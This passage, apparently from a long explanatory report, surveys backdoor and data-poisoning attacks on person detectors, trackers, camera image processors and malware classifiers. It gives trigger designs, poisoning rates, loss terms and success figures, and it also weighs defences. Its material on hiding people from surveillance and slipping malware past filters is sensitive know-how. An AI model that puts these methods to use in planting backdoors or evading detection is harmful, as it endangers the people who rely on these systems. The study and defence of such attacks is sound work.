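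The researchers put the poisoning rate at about 3%. They later added 50 images taken in poor light or from further away, which brings the rate to just under 4% of the roughly 14,600 images.

The researchers tested the detectors on 19 videos, filmed with an iPhone 11 at 60 frames a second. None of the people who wore the bear shirts in these videos appeared in the training images. In two videos of a crowded canteen, the bystanders did not know an experiment was under way.

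The backdoor barely changed the detectors' standard accuracy scores. Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), an average over all classes that rises when a detector finds more of the objects or draws fewer wrong boxes. YOLOv3 scored 86.2% without the backdoor and 86.1% with it. CenterNet scored 76.5% both times, and YOLOv4 scored a point higher with the backdoor. Any damage would most likely show in the "person" class, but no detector lost more than half a point there.

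The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the person in the blue shirt. It leaves out one of the car park videos, in which the logo was never visible. The last two columns are for Faster R-CNN, first with poisoned data alone and then with the attacker also controlling the training.

| Scene | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN, data only | Faster R-CNN, controlled training |
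|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors (3 videos) | 1–2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% | 4.0% | 89.2% |
| Corridor (1) | up to 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% | 1.6% | 98.7% |
| Moving camera (1) | up to 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 3.8% | 97.4% |
| Open air (5) | up to 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 5.3% | 95.0% |
| Car park entrance (3) | up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.4% | 100% |
| Basketball court, over 10 people (3) | 1–10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 3.0% | 88.5% |
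| **Average of these 16 videos** | | 97.9% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 14.3% | 94.0% |
| Canteen crowd (2) | under 4 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | not reported | 100% |

The YOLO detectors did worst at hiding the wearer indoors, although the camera was only a metre or two away. Ma and colleagues attribute this to poor light. They conclude that light and distance matter most because both determine how clearly the camera captures the logo. The number of other people in the picture made little difference.

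Without the 50 extra images, YOLOv3's average was 85.9%, and in one of the basketball videos the wearer escaped detection in only 58% of frames. With them, the wearer escaped detection in 100% of that video's frames. An attacker who can't predict the conditions at the target site should probably expect results closer to the lower figures.

*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports results for a trigger consisting of a face pattern on a T-shirt. The attack success rate was 58% with 1% of the data poisoned, 78% with 2%, 85% with 5% and only 90% with 50%. Ma and colleagues' poisoning rate is therefore near the point where more poison adds little, though the two studies used different detectors and shirts.

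### When the shirt fails, and when the wrong shirt works

The bear is on the front of the shirt, so a camera behind the wearer cannot see the whole trigger. In the video that the table leaves out, people walked down the car park ramp with their backs to the camera, and the detector missed the wearer in only 5 of 661 frames.

In two of the other videos, the wearer turned around or the camera moved behind them, and the detectors found the person while the logo was out of view. Yet the attack's published success rate on one of these videos is 100% against two of the three one-stage detectors, so the researchers presumably excluded those frames. The published rates therefore measure how well the attack works while the logo is visible, and someone walking around normally would be hidden for less of the time.

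The backdoor also hid some people it wasn't meant to. Shirts with the bear in red and grey, colours absent from the training images, did not trigger it. But people wearing three other blue shirts with different patterns went undetected in 0%, 0.4% and 14.5% of frames. This is probably because the cover samples varied only the colour, so the model learned the colour rule more strictly than the pattern rule. A stranger in another blue shirt might briefly go undetected, which could harm the stranger or make the system's owner suspicious. The researchers expect that cover samples with other patterns would mostly fix this.

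### Why Faster R-CNN resisted

Poisoned data alone hardly worked on Faster R-CNN. The average of 14% is inflated by two of the car park videos, which scored 89% and 81%. Without them, the average is about 4%. The paper doesn't explain those two results, and a third video from the same ramp scored only 5%. It also doesn't report how often a clean Faster R-CNN missed people in the two high-scoring videos, which would be useful to know.

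Ma and colleagues trace the resistance to how the region proposal network learns. For each training image, the program picks about 256 anchors as examples. It takes foreground examples from anchors that closely match an annotated box and background examples at random from the rest. A person without a box counts as background. If 1% of the background anchors cover that person, a sample of 256 will include only two or three of them, so the network has few examples from which to learn to reject the trigger.

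Someone who controls the training can remove this obstacle. The researchers made two changes:

- They annotated the wearer correctly, so that the program would reliably pick the matching anchors, and then switched those anchors from foreground to background.
- They made a copy of each poisoned image with a plain block of colour over the wearer, and added a term to the loss that penalised any difference between the network's internal features for the two versions. This trains the network to process the wearer as if nobody were there.

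With the same poisoned images, the attack's average success rate rose from 14% to 94%, and mAP stayed at 79.8%. Faster R-CNN therefore gives some protection against an attacker who only supplies training data, but very little against one who controls the training itself.

In other studies, the contrast between one-stage and two-stage detectors looks less clear. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) defined four attacks on object detectors. A trigger can create a box where there is no object, change the class of a nearby object, change the class of every object in the picture, or make an object disappear. For the disappearance attack, they digitally added a small chessboard pattern to the people in 20% of the training images and deleted those people's boxes. Faster R-CNN then missed 67% and 80% of the people with the pattern on two data sets, whereas YOLOv3 missed 55% and 57%. Clean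 models missed under 5% of these people, so the pattern wasn't simply covering them up.

The much higher poisoning rate could explain why Faster R-CNN was vulnerable here, since more poisoned people give the program more chances to sample them. But raising the rate doesn't work reliably. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tested box deletion on traffic signs, with a small blue square as the trigger, and found that adding poison made the attack only modestly more effective while badly damaging normal accuracy. The table shows the share of signs that disappeared at the paper's standard settings.

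| Detector | Type | Trigger always in the same places | Trigger position varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | 4% | 4% |
| FCOS | one-stage | 59% | 28% |
| YOLOv5 | one-stage | 65% | 17% |
| DINO | transformer | 94% | 87% |

The one-stage detectors were more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN, but the attack was far from fully effective against them. The trigger was at most 24 pixels wide, so one covering a whole shirt might well have worked better.

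Dunnett and colleagues also strengthened the attack by changing the loss. For every candidate box that overlaps a triggered object, their method adds a penalty of

−ln(1 − σ(z − τ))

Here z is the candidate's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a cut-off, and σ converts a score into a probability, as in the toy classifier. If τ is 0, a confident detection with z = 4 has a loss of 4.02 and a rejected one with z = −4 has a loss of 0.02, so training lowers the score of every such candidate. With half of the training images poisoned, this attack raised the disappearance rate on Faster R-CNN from 4% to 95%, but the rate reached only 62% with real triggers on real signs.

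The trigger's position can also limit an attack on a transformer. Liu and colleagues trained DETR to label every object as a person when a patch appeared in the top left corner of the image. When they moved the patch across the image in 144 steps, the attack success rate averaged only about 4%. They solved this by photographing a mug from several angles and inserting it into the training images at many sizes and positions. The problem is smaller for a shirt, because it is always on the person it is supposed to hide.

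*AnywhereDoor* (2025) trains a detector together with a program that generates a different trigger for each of the attacker's goals, so a single backdoored model supports five kinds of attack.

### After fine-tuning

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the attack still works after a user downloads the backdoored CenterNet and trains it to detect two new objects, elephants and stop signs. They retrained the model on clean images, first with most layers frozen and then with none frozen. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 79%.

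The loss was uneven. The wearer remained completely hidden in the three indoor videos and the one with the moving camera, all filmed within about two metres. In the other 12 videos the average was 71%, with a low of 53%. The backdoor still worked on a large, clear view of the shirt but had become much less reliable at the distances typical of surveillance cameras.

### What 98% means for an alarm

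Even at YOLOv3's average of 97.9%, the detector would still find a person in about 13 of the 600 frames captured during ten seconds at 60 frames a second (600 × 0.0212 = 12.7). That is more than enough to trigger a system that raises an alarm after a single detection. If detections were scattered at random, the chance of getting through ten seconds without one would be 0.9788^600, or roughly 1 in 380,000.

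In 11 of the 16 videos, YOLOv3 did not detect the wearer in any counted frame. Most of its detections came from two of the indoor videos, where it detected the wearer in 11% and 17% of frames. The video with the 17% rate lasted only six seconds, so YOLOv3 detected the wearer in about 60 frames, or one second in total.

The result therefore depends on the alarm rule. An alarm that needs only one detection would have caught the wearer in 5 of the 16 videos. An alarm that needs 30 detections in a row, or half a second, could have caught them in at most two, and only if the detections came together. (The published averages don't show how they were spread within each video.)

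Operators have good reason to avoid the stricter rule. At 60 frames a second, a detector that mistakenly reports a person once in every 10,000 frames would raise over 500 false alarms a day. Many systems also analyse fewer frames. At five frames a second, the detector has 50 chances in ten seconds instead of 600, and the expected number of detections drops to about one. But whenever the wearer's back is to the camera, the detector has a clear view of them.

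The definition of success also favours the attacker. Ma and colleagues count a frame as a success unless a box overlaps the person with an IoU of at least 0.5. If the detector boxes only the head and chest of a standing person, covering the top 45% of the correct box, the IoU is 0.45 and the frame counts as a success. An alarm that responds to any "person" box would still go off. They do not report how many successes were of this kind.

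Some earlier studies used an even less suitable measure, taking a fall in mAP as evidence that objects had disappeared. When Dunnett and colleagues looked at the output of one such attack, they found duplicate and stray boxes near the objects, which lower mAP without hiding anything.

Even a perfect cloaking backdoor removes only the detector's box around a person. A guard watching the screen still sees the person, and so does anyone who later plays back the recording, unless a separate attack removes the person from the video. The backdoor is most useful where nobody looks at the video until the software raises an alarm.

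### Printed patches, which need no tampering

An attacker who cannot tamper with the detector can try an adversarial example instead. Thys and colleagues kept YOLOv2's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels of a patch, about 40 cm square when printed, to minimise the highest objectness score in the picture. They also favoured printable colours and smooth transitions between them. During the search, they randomly rotated and resized the patch and changed its brightness so that it would still work in front of a camera.

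The researchers measured the effect by digitally adding patches to photographs of pedestrians. At a fixed threshold, a patch of random noise reduced the share of people detected from 100% to 87%, and their best patch reduced it to 26%. The 100% is true by definition because they used the detector's own boxes as the correct answers. Another version of the patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector tended to report a teddy bear instead of a person. In real footage, a printed patch generally hid a person who held it in the right position, but the researchers did not measure how often. The patch worked poorly on Faster R-CNN.

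In 2022, Ma and colleagues compared published success rates for patches with those for their backdoor:

| Method | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on cardboard (Thys and colleagues' method) | YOLOv2 | 19% | 17% |
| Patch printed on a T-shirt | YOLOv2 | 64% | 47% |
| Backdoor with the blue shirt | YOLOv3 | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| Backdoor with the blue shirt | YOLOv4 | 94.7% | 99.4% |

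These rates come from different videos and different detectors, and Ma and colleagues present the comparison only as a general guide. The comparison is also out of date because Zhou, Chan and colleagues described more robust printed clothing in 2025. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) covers a wide range of patches, including ones designed for Faster R-CNN and separate pieces for the face, arms and legs.

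Thys and colleagues needed the detector's weights to compute their patch, and the patch looks strange. But most intruders would find it much harder to tamper with a detector before it goes into use than to print a patch.

### Infrared cameras

An infrared camera records heat, so the colour of a shirt is useless as a trigger. Yin and colleagues used temperature instead. Their trigger was a small sign with an electric heater, which cost less than $5 and which the attacker could switch by remote control. They fitted a formula that converts the sign's temperature in degrees Celsius, T, to brightness in the camera's picture, on a scale from 0 to 255:

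brightness = 0.00014221 × T⁴ − 15.476

In a thermal camera's image, a sign at 26.6 °C appears dark, with a pixel value of about 56, and a sign at 36.8 °C appears almost white, with a value of about 245. The sign looks the same to human eyes at both temperatures.

The team attacked the detection of cars rather than people. In a parking lot, a backdoor set to respond to a warm sign made 95.7% of the cars with the sign disappear, compared with 9.4% when the sign was cool. A backdoor set to respond to a cool sign worked in 98.4% of cases. This sensitivity to temperature depended on cover samples, without which signs at the wrong temperature still set off the backdoor more than half the time in digital tests. In a second attack, one sign at a fixed place hid all the cars within a certain distance, and a warmer sign covered a larger area.

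These physical results are probably optimistic. The researchers took their training and test images from footage of the same places, and in the second attack the sign always stood in the same position. They also didn't test whether a heated object could hide a person, whose body heat changes the image around the object.

### Backdoors in later stages

A surveillance system often passes each box the detector draws to other models, which track the person, recognise them on another camera or classify what they are doing. If the detector draws no box around someone, those models receive no input for that person. An attacker who cannot tamper with the detector may still be able to plant a backdoor in one of the later models.

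A tracker follows a chosen object from frame to frame and can often bridge moments when the detector loses it. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) describes an attack on a type of tracker that compares the target's features with those of each new frame. The attacker alternates between training the tracker to work normally and training it to produce very different features when the trigger is present. Attaching the trigger to the target in only one or a few frames was enough for the target to escape. The attack was tested both digitally and physically. More recent work studies models that outline an object throughout a video after a user has pointed to it. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) examines these models and uses several older image attacks, including BadNets, as baselines.

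Person re-identification matches people across cameras by their general appearance, usually when their faces are too small to recognise. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification* (2022) attacked such models with digital triggers that people can't see. *DiffPhysBA* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) made a purple bag the trigger. It used an image generator to add the bag to people in the training pictures, then tested the models on people carrying an actual bag. They matched 69–94% of the carriers to a person chosen by the attacker, depending on the model and the training data.

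Some of those models became much less accurate on ordinary images. One fell from 72% to 53% and another from 84% to 67%, which any buyer would notice. Others lost less than a percentage point. The physical test was also hard for models without a backdoor, which placed the right person among their top ten matches only 15–61% of the time. Someone who only wants to avoid a match may therefore not need a backdoor. The backdoor mainly helps make the system mistake the carrier for a particular other person.

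Other models classify what is happening in a video, such as a fight or a fall. *Look, Listen, and Attack* (2023) uses the kinds of glitch that occur naturally in video as triggers, and reports high success rates on several action recognition models. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (2023) spreads a faint trigger over consecutive frames, so a defence that checks one frame at a time has little to find. Anomaly detectors instead learn only what is normal and flag everything else. *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (Cheng and Yuan, 2024) plants backdoors in two of these, which were built for sequences of data in general and not specifically for video.

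The triggers in the two attacks on action recognition are changes to the video signal, not physical objects like the shirt and the bag. A person walking past the camera cannot produce them, so the attacker needs access to the feed between the camera and the model.

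## Removing a person from the recorded video

A cloaking backdoor in a detector suppresses the box around a person but leaves the video unchanged. A backdoor in the software that turns the sensor's readings into a picture can remove the person from the video itself. The guard's screen and the stored recording then show an empty scene, and every model that analyses the video receives the same altered footage.

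### From sensor readings to a picture

A camera sensor measures only brightness. To record colour, manufacturers cover each pixel with a red, green or blue filter, commonly in blocks of two green pixels, one red and one blue, so every pixel lacks two of the three colours. The image signal processor (ISP) turns these raw readings into an ordinary picture. The order of its steps varies between manufacturers, but da Silva, da Silva and colleagues (2023), in *ISP meets Deep Learning*, describe the usual ones:

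1. Subtract the small signal that the sensor gives even in darkness.
2. Replace defective pixels, for instance with the average of their neighbours.
3. Correct the colours for the lighting (white balance), often by assuming that the whole scene averages out to grey.
4. Estimate the two missing colours at each pixel from the pixels around it (demosaicing).
5. Reduce noise, the random variation between pixels.
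6. Sharpen edges and clean up flaws that the earlier steps introduced.

Traditional ISPs use hand-designed formulas for these steps. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) notes that such methods are easy to interpret and troubleshoot and need no large training set. They work poorly in the dark, because a camera brightens a dim picture by multiplying the readings, which also multiplies the noise. If a pixel's true value is 10 and noise has shifted it by 5, brightening by a factor of 16 raises the true value to 160 and the error to 80.

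A neural network trained on pairs of noisy and clean pictures can remove more of the noise before the camera brightens the picture. According to Hanwha Vision's *AI Image Enhancements of Wisenet 9* (2025), the company's surveillance chip has one processor for such a network and a second that runs object detection and re-identification on the cleaned picture. Hikvision, another large camera maker, also advertises AI image signal processing for low light.

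These networks compute the output pixels, and their training determines what those pixels show. Suppliers present them as safe for evidence. In *Generative AI vs. CNN-Based Low-Light Enhancement*, Enbuska (2025) writes for the software company Visidon that they only clarify what the camera captured, whereas generative AI makes up missing detail. Honest training aims for this, but the network's structure doesn't enforce it.

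### How the invisibility cloak works

Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Invisibility Cloak*, planted a backdoor that makes such networks remove anyone wearing a particular patterned cloak and fill in a plausible background. In their main setting, the attacker is a vendor who trains the network but cannot change its architecture or the code that runs it.

The researchers first paired a trigger with a fixed replacement image. This could hide a stop sign, but only behind large squares that anybody would notice. The attacker can't prepare a better replacement because nobody knows in advance what will be behind the person, so the network has to generate a background from the surroundings, a task called inpainting.

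Inpainting programs usually need a mask, a second image that marks the area to fill. The attacker cannot supply one once the camera is in use, so the cloak has to mark the area. Its fabric repeats a small pattern, which makes almost any visible piece recognisable despite folds, distance and the wearer's shape.

To make the training pairs, the researchers photographed and filmed a person in the cloak and cut the figure out of each picture with an existing segmentation program. They then pasted these cut-outs onto the noisy pictures in ordinary training data:

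x_t = x × (1 − m) + (t + n) × m

Here x is the noisy picture, t is the cut-out and n is noise like that in the rest of the picture. Without the added noise, the network might learn that a noise-free area is the trigger, and then fail on a real cloak. The mask m, needed only during training, is 1 on the cloak and 0 elsewhere. The correct answer for each pair is the original clean picture, which has no person in it.

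The loss has four parts:

L = L_outside + L_inside + 0.01 × L_features + L_realism

- L_outside measures pixel errors in the rest of the picture, which keeps the network good at its normal job.
- L_inside measures pixel errors where the cloak was, which teaches the network to replace it with the background.
- L_features compares the painted area with the real background using the internal features of an existing image classifier, so that textures and shapes match as well as single pixels.
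- L_realism comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell painted patches of 70 by 70 pixels from real ones. If it gives a painted patch a 10% chance of being real, the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.3. At 90%, the loss is only 0.1.

A network trained only on pixel errors leaves a blur in the shape of the removed person. Suppose the hidden background at some pixel is equally likely to have a brightness of 40, 100 or 220. Guessing 100 gives an average error of 60, while guessing 40 or 220 gives 80 or 100. The network learns to output a middling value at each hidden pixel, which produces the blur. The discriminator can easily detect this, so L_realism pushes the network to produce one sharp, believable background, even if it differs from the real one.

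In measurements on real footage, adding L_features and L_realism made the painted areas look more natural, but their pixel values matched the true background slightly less closely. The network generated the details in these areas, so an investigator can't treat them as even a poor view of what was behind the intruder.

### Results on pictures and video

Zhu and colleagues attacked four tasks: removing noise, removing rain, removing haze, and converting raw readings directly into a finished picture. For each task, they used both U-Net, an older convolutional design, and Restormer, a transformer.

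The backdoor did little damage to normal picture quality. The standard measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the output is closer to the clean picture. It fell from 28.8 to 28.2 decibels on average across the eight networks, or about 15% more squared error. The worst case was U-Net on rain, which fell from 31.2 to 29.5 decibels, or nearly 50% more squared error. A buyer with a clean version of the same network would notice that drop, but few buyers have one. A backdoored Restormer also matched or beat a clean U-Net on PSNR in all four tasks, so a vendor could hide the loss by offering a better architecture.

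To test the attack on moving people, the team filmed 15 clips of someone walking in the cloak. They used 13 for training and validation and the other two, with 960 frames, for testing. They then ran YOLO11X, a recent detector in the YOLO series, on the output to look for people.

| Network | Loss | Frames in which YOLO11X found the person |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 95.0% |
| U-Net | pixel errors only | 0.5% |
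| U-Net | all four parts | 0% |
| Restormer | pixel errors only | 1.7% |
| Restormer | all four parts | 0% |

Zero out of 960 frames is weaker evidence than it seems, because the frames came from only two clips and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The test is therefore closer to two trials than to 960. The noise was also artificial, drawn from the same bell curve at every pixel, whereas real noise depends on the sensor's model and settings. The team didn't test any camera maker's own network.

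Hanwha Vision's chip replaces noisy pixels partly with data from earlier frames. A backdoored network with access to frames from before the intruder arrived might be able to copy the true background instead of inventing one. This could make the attack easier in a real camera, but nobody seems to have tested it.

On average, the network painted over more than 96% of the cloak's pixels. It failed where the inside of the cloak showed, since the lining doesn't carry the pattern, and where an obstacle hid all of the person except part of a leg. Changes in indoor lighting made little difference. In some pictures, the person vanished but their shadow or reflection remained.

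### Can people see that someone is missing?

To test human observers, Zhu and colleagues showed 89 people ten grids of nine pictures and asked them to pick out every picture containing a person. Of the 90 pictures, 36 came from the attack, 28 showed the cloaked person unaltered, 11 showed a person in ordinary clothes and 15 showed only background. Respondents spotted the cloaked person in 91.5% of the unaltered pictures but only 26.8% of the attacked ones.

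Zhu and colleagues write in their introduction that this deceived 73% of volunteers, but 73% is the share of attacked pictures that respondents missed, not the share of respondents who missed every one. Someone who looks at many frames has many chances to notice something odd.

The respondents then saw ten more attacked pictures and learned that each contained an invisible person. Over 80% of respondents gave at least 3 on a five-point scale for how hard the person's hiding place was to detect, but a 3 meant only "detectable with some effort".

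All these pictures were stills, and a shadow crossing the floor by itself in a video would probably attract more attention. Both networks also process each frame separately, so the generated background might flicker as the person moves. However, the respondents were looking for people, and a guard watching a wall of screens at night is likely to be less attentive.

The cloak has to cover most of the body, and its strange pattern is conspicuous to anyone who meets the wearer. Like the cloaking backdoors in detectors, the attack suits places monitored only by cameras.

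### Poisoning the data alone

A supplier of training data cannot add a discriminator to the developer's loss, so Zhu and colleagues first trained their own network with all four parts of the loss, then used its output as the "clean" picture in the poisoned pairs. Each poisoned input then has one definite target instead of many possible backgrounds, and the developer's network can learn to reproduce it using an ordinary pixel-error loss.

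The experiments used poisoning rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Higher rates gave better inpainting, and at 5% and 10% this method hid the person from YOLO11X much more reliably than pairing the cloaked person with the original background. At 1% and 2%, the networks recognised the cloak but filled it in imperfectly.

Poisoned pairs should be fairly easy to find because only one picture in each pair contains a person. A program could flag pairs whose differences are far too large to be noise.

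### A small patch on a stop sign

In a second version of the attack, a small patch makes the network remove the whole object the patch is attached to. The researchers chose stop signs as the object and a 16-by-16-pixel coloured square as the trigger. The square covered between 0.6% and 10% of the sign. Stop signs without the patch stayed in both pictures of their training pairs, so they served as cover samples.

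In digital tests, the four backdoored networks painted over 96–99.6% of the sign's pixels when the patch was present and 0.6–3.9% when it was absent. The team then printed 20 pictures of stop signs and the patch on ordinary paper and placed the patch by hand:

| Position of the patch | Sign fully removed | Partly removed | Not removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the sign | 17 of 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Corner of the sign | 14 of 20 | 6 | 0 |
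| Next to the sign | 9 of 20 | 3 | 8 |

The networks had only seen the patch in the centre during training, so the other two rows show that they learned a rule that doesn't strictly require the patch to be there. This helps an attacker who can't place the patch precisely, but a nearby sticker could also remove a sign by accident. Removal also worked on an aluminium stop sign.

The same approach could in principle replace the conspicuous cloak with a badge that removes its wearer from the video. However, the researchers did not try this, and people vary much more than stop signs in shape, pose and clothing.

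### Defences they tested

The most promising test is to search for the trigger by looking for a patch that the network paints over with background when the patch is pasted onto trusted pictures. With only 100 pictures, this search distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones in most cases, and for the cloak backdoors it found patterns that resembled the fabric. It didn't recover the trigger of the full patch attack on Restormer. For the patch version trained on pixel errors alone, it succeeded only after a sudden change during the search, so a defender who stopped too early could mistake a backdoored Restormer for a clean one.

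Whether the backdoor could be removed also depended on the architecture. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 clean pictures steadily weakened the backdoor in U-Net. Fine-tuning combined with pruning 90% of the units in one layer removed it, with a small loss in quality. Neither method worked on Restormer.

The removal is harder to detect for a camera's owner who has only the finished video. IID-Net, a program designed to detect inpainting, did no better than guessing. ManTraNet, which is designed to detect many kinds of forgery, scored 0.88 on U-Net's output and 0.70 on Restormer's, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The leftover shadows and reflections might be a better clue. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking for them but did not build a tool to do so.

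### A missed alarm and a false recording

Suppose somebody steals from a storeroom at night and the detector has a cloaking backdoor. No alarm goes off, but the next morning the owner can watch the recording and see a person in a blue bear shirt. The owner could also run the video through a different company's detector. The recording therefore provides evidence of who did it and how the system failed.

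With a backdoor in the ISP, the recording shows goods disappearing from an empty room, or just an empty room if the thief's body hid the goods. Running three other detectors on the recording won't help, because they all receive the same false frames. The recording may also mislead investigators, who might conclude that the theft happened elsewhere or suspect an employee another camera filmed nearby. A second camera covering the same room would help only if its ISP came from a different supplier.

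In a car, the missed detection may be the more urgent danger, since a crash can happen within seconds whether or not the video is accurate. But the recording would later make it look as if there had been no stop sign.

Existing rules for video evidence assume that an accurate original exists. In *AI video analytics raises new questions over evidence integrity and customer data*, Callum Wilson of the video analytics company Eluviant says that enhanced footage may help people interpret a scene while "the unaltered recording remains the evidence". Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* describes a case in which the state's expert objected that an enhanced video had 16 times as many pixels as the original. The expert could compare it with the original, but when the camera itself enhances the footage, the enhanced version is the only recording.

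Digital signatures don't solve this either. The industry body ONVIF has developed a standard for signing video in the camera, so that anyone can later check whether it was changed. ONVIF (2026) published a release candidate in August and expected to finalise the standard at the end of the year. In *Building Trust into Modern Video Surveillance Systems* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Security Business, Fredrik Nilsson of the camera maker Axis argues that signing on the device is the only way to guarantee authenticity. But ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026) covers encoded video, not raw video. If the ISP has already removed a person, the camera will sign the altered video with a valid signature.

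### Keeping the raw data

Zhu and colleagues assume that the camera discards the raw readings as soon as the ISP has used them. If the camera kept them, an examiner could process them again with traditional formulas or another supplier's network. The resulting video would be noisier but would still show the person.

Storing all the raw data would be expensive. A sensor with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 8 terabytes of it a day, compared with roughly 43 gigabytes for compressed video at 4 megabits a second. Storing one raw frame every ten seconds would take only about 27 gigabytes a day, and anyone who stayed in view for ten seconds would appear in at least one. The owner could also automatically compare these frames with the finished video to find large areas that don't match.

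Zhu and colleagues discuss a related idea, blending the ISP's input into its output so that a removed person partly shows through. They point out that this would worsen the picture, and that an attacker who knew about the blending could train the network to cancel it out. A separate raw copy avoids both problems because the network never processes it.

The owner still has to trust whatever saves the copy. A vendor who controls the rest of the camera's software could falsify the raw frames too, unless the sensor signs them first. IOB's *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026) describes a chip, developed with researchers at ETH Zurich, that signs data inside the sensor. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes an Apple system for photographs that goes further. The sensor signs the raw frame, and Apple's servers check the signatures and produce the viewable picture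 from that frame using settings anyone can inspect.

Other designs remain vulnerable to a backdoored ISP. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, includes a rough check for excessive changes by the ISP, but it explicitly assumes that manufacturers build trustworthy ISPs, which is false when a vendor plants a backdoor.

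## Getting past malware, intrusion and content filters

Malware detectors scan files, intrusion detectors scan network traffic, and content filters scan messages or uploaded pictures. An attacker who plants a backdoor in one of these systems wants it to label a harmful item as harmless whenever the item contains the trigger.

The harmful item must also still work with the trigger in it. A shirt used as a trigger doesn't hinder the person wearing it, but changing the wrong byte in a program can stop it from running. Spam is easier to alter, because one odd word seldom stops a reader from understanding the message.

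### Why antivirus companies train on strangers' files

Most research on backdoors in malware detectors concerns static classifiers, which classify a file without running it. They are fast enough to check a program before it opens, so many security products use one for initial screening. Some read the file's raw bytes, while others turn the file into a list of features, such as its size or the number of web addresses in it. EMBER, a public research dataset, describes each of 1.1 million Windows programs by 2,351 features.

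Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain in the main early study, *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, that a good classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs and many versions of popular ones. Security companies therefore often take files from services where anyone can upload a program. These services run each file through several antivirus engines, whose verdicts determine its label.

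An attacker can easily add files to this stream but can't choose their labels, so the poisoning has to be clean-label. The attacker uploads harmless programs that contain the trigger, and the engines correctly label them harmless. A classifier trained on these files may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then puts the same trigger into malware. Severi and colleagues think a dishonest hired trainer, as in BadNets, is much less likely here because security companies prefer to control their own training.

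### From a list of features to a working program

Severi and colleagues chose their triggers with SHAP, which estimates how far each feature pushed a classifier towards "malicious" or "harmless". The table shows how much malware got past the poisoned classifiers once it carried the trigger, counting only malware that a clean classifier had caught.

| Files | Classifier | Features in the trigger | Poisoning rate | Triggered malware missed |
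|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs, any feature allowed | decision trees | 8 | 1% | over 97% |
| Windows programs, any feature allowed | neural network | 32 | 1% | 95% |
| Windows programs, only features that a tool can change in a real file | decision trees | 17 | 1% | 44% |
| PDF documents | decision trees (random forest) | 30 | 1.5% | 79% |
| Android apps | linear classifier | 30 | 2% | 57% |

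The results in the first two rows come from editing lists of numbers, without checking that any real program could have those numbers. Most of EMBER's features are scrambled summaries that nobody can set to a chosen value. Only 35 can be edited directly, and only 17 of those can be changed without affecting other features. When the attack was limited to those 17, the share of malware that the decision trees missed fell by more than half.

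Severi and colleagues also ran programs with the trigger in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer for observing suspicious files. The harmless programs all kept their "harmless" label. Some of the malware couldn't carry the trigger, mostly because the files were already too large, and only 61–66% of the malware that could carry it still worked. Overall, they estimate that an attacker could use up to 47% of existing malware. If a file's ability to carry the trigger is unrelated to its chance of being missed, about one existing malware file in five would both work and go undetected (0.47 × 0.44 ≈ 0.21). An attacker who writes new malware to suit the trigger could achieve a higher success rate.

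An attacker with less information does worse. When the attacker used a different model from the victim's, a fifth of the victim's training data and a less conspicuous trigger, the classifier missed about 11% of malware containing the trigger at a 1% poisoning rate and 40% at 4%.

The conspicuous triggers were also easier to find. A standard outlier filter removed all 6,000 poisoned files for the 44% attack, along with about 11,500 clean ones. A version designed to blend in with ordinary harmless software lost only 204 of its 6,000 poisoned files, but the classifier then missed just 17% of triggered malware. Reese and colleagues saw the same difficulty when they planted such backdoors in neural networks that classify Android apps. The best existing detection method they tried had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the blended version. (The AUC is the chance that a detector finds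 a random backdoored model more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

### A backdoor for one family of malware

A malware author has little reason to protect anyone else's malware. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, used this to make a backdoor harder to detect. Malware by the same author tends to share features, and their trigger is meant to work only in combination with those features. In the toy classifier, that would be

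score = u + v × b × m

where b marks the trigger, as before, and m is 1 if the file belongs to the attacker's family. For anyone else's malware, m is 0 and the trigger does nothing.

The researchers used 149,534 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. They poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 apps, all harmless and correctly labelled. Across ten target families, the trigger hid 74–98% of the attacker's malware. It also hid 9–66% of other malware, so for some families the backdoor wasn't very selective. It was least selective for families whose features were common in malware generally, because the model had little to distinguish them from other malware.

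With triggers made from the code of real harmless apps, the attack still hid 93%, 79% and 92% of the malware in the three families tested. It lost much less effectiveness than the attack in Severi and colleagues' Windows experiment, perhaps because its designers chose the trigger from features they already had suitable code for.

The selective backdoor also evaded the strongest detection method tested, which had an AUC of 0.96 against an ordinary backdoor on the same Android data but only 0.52–0.55 against the selective one.

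All the apps dated from 2015 and 2016, and the researchers split them randomly into training and test sets. The test malware was therefore no newer than the training malware, whereas a deployed detector has to catch malware that appears after its training.

### Tests on newer files

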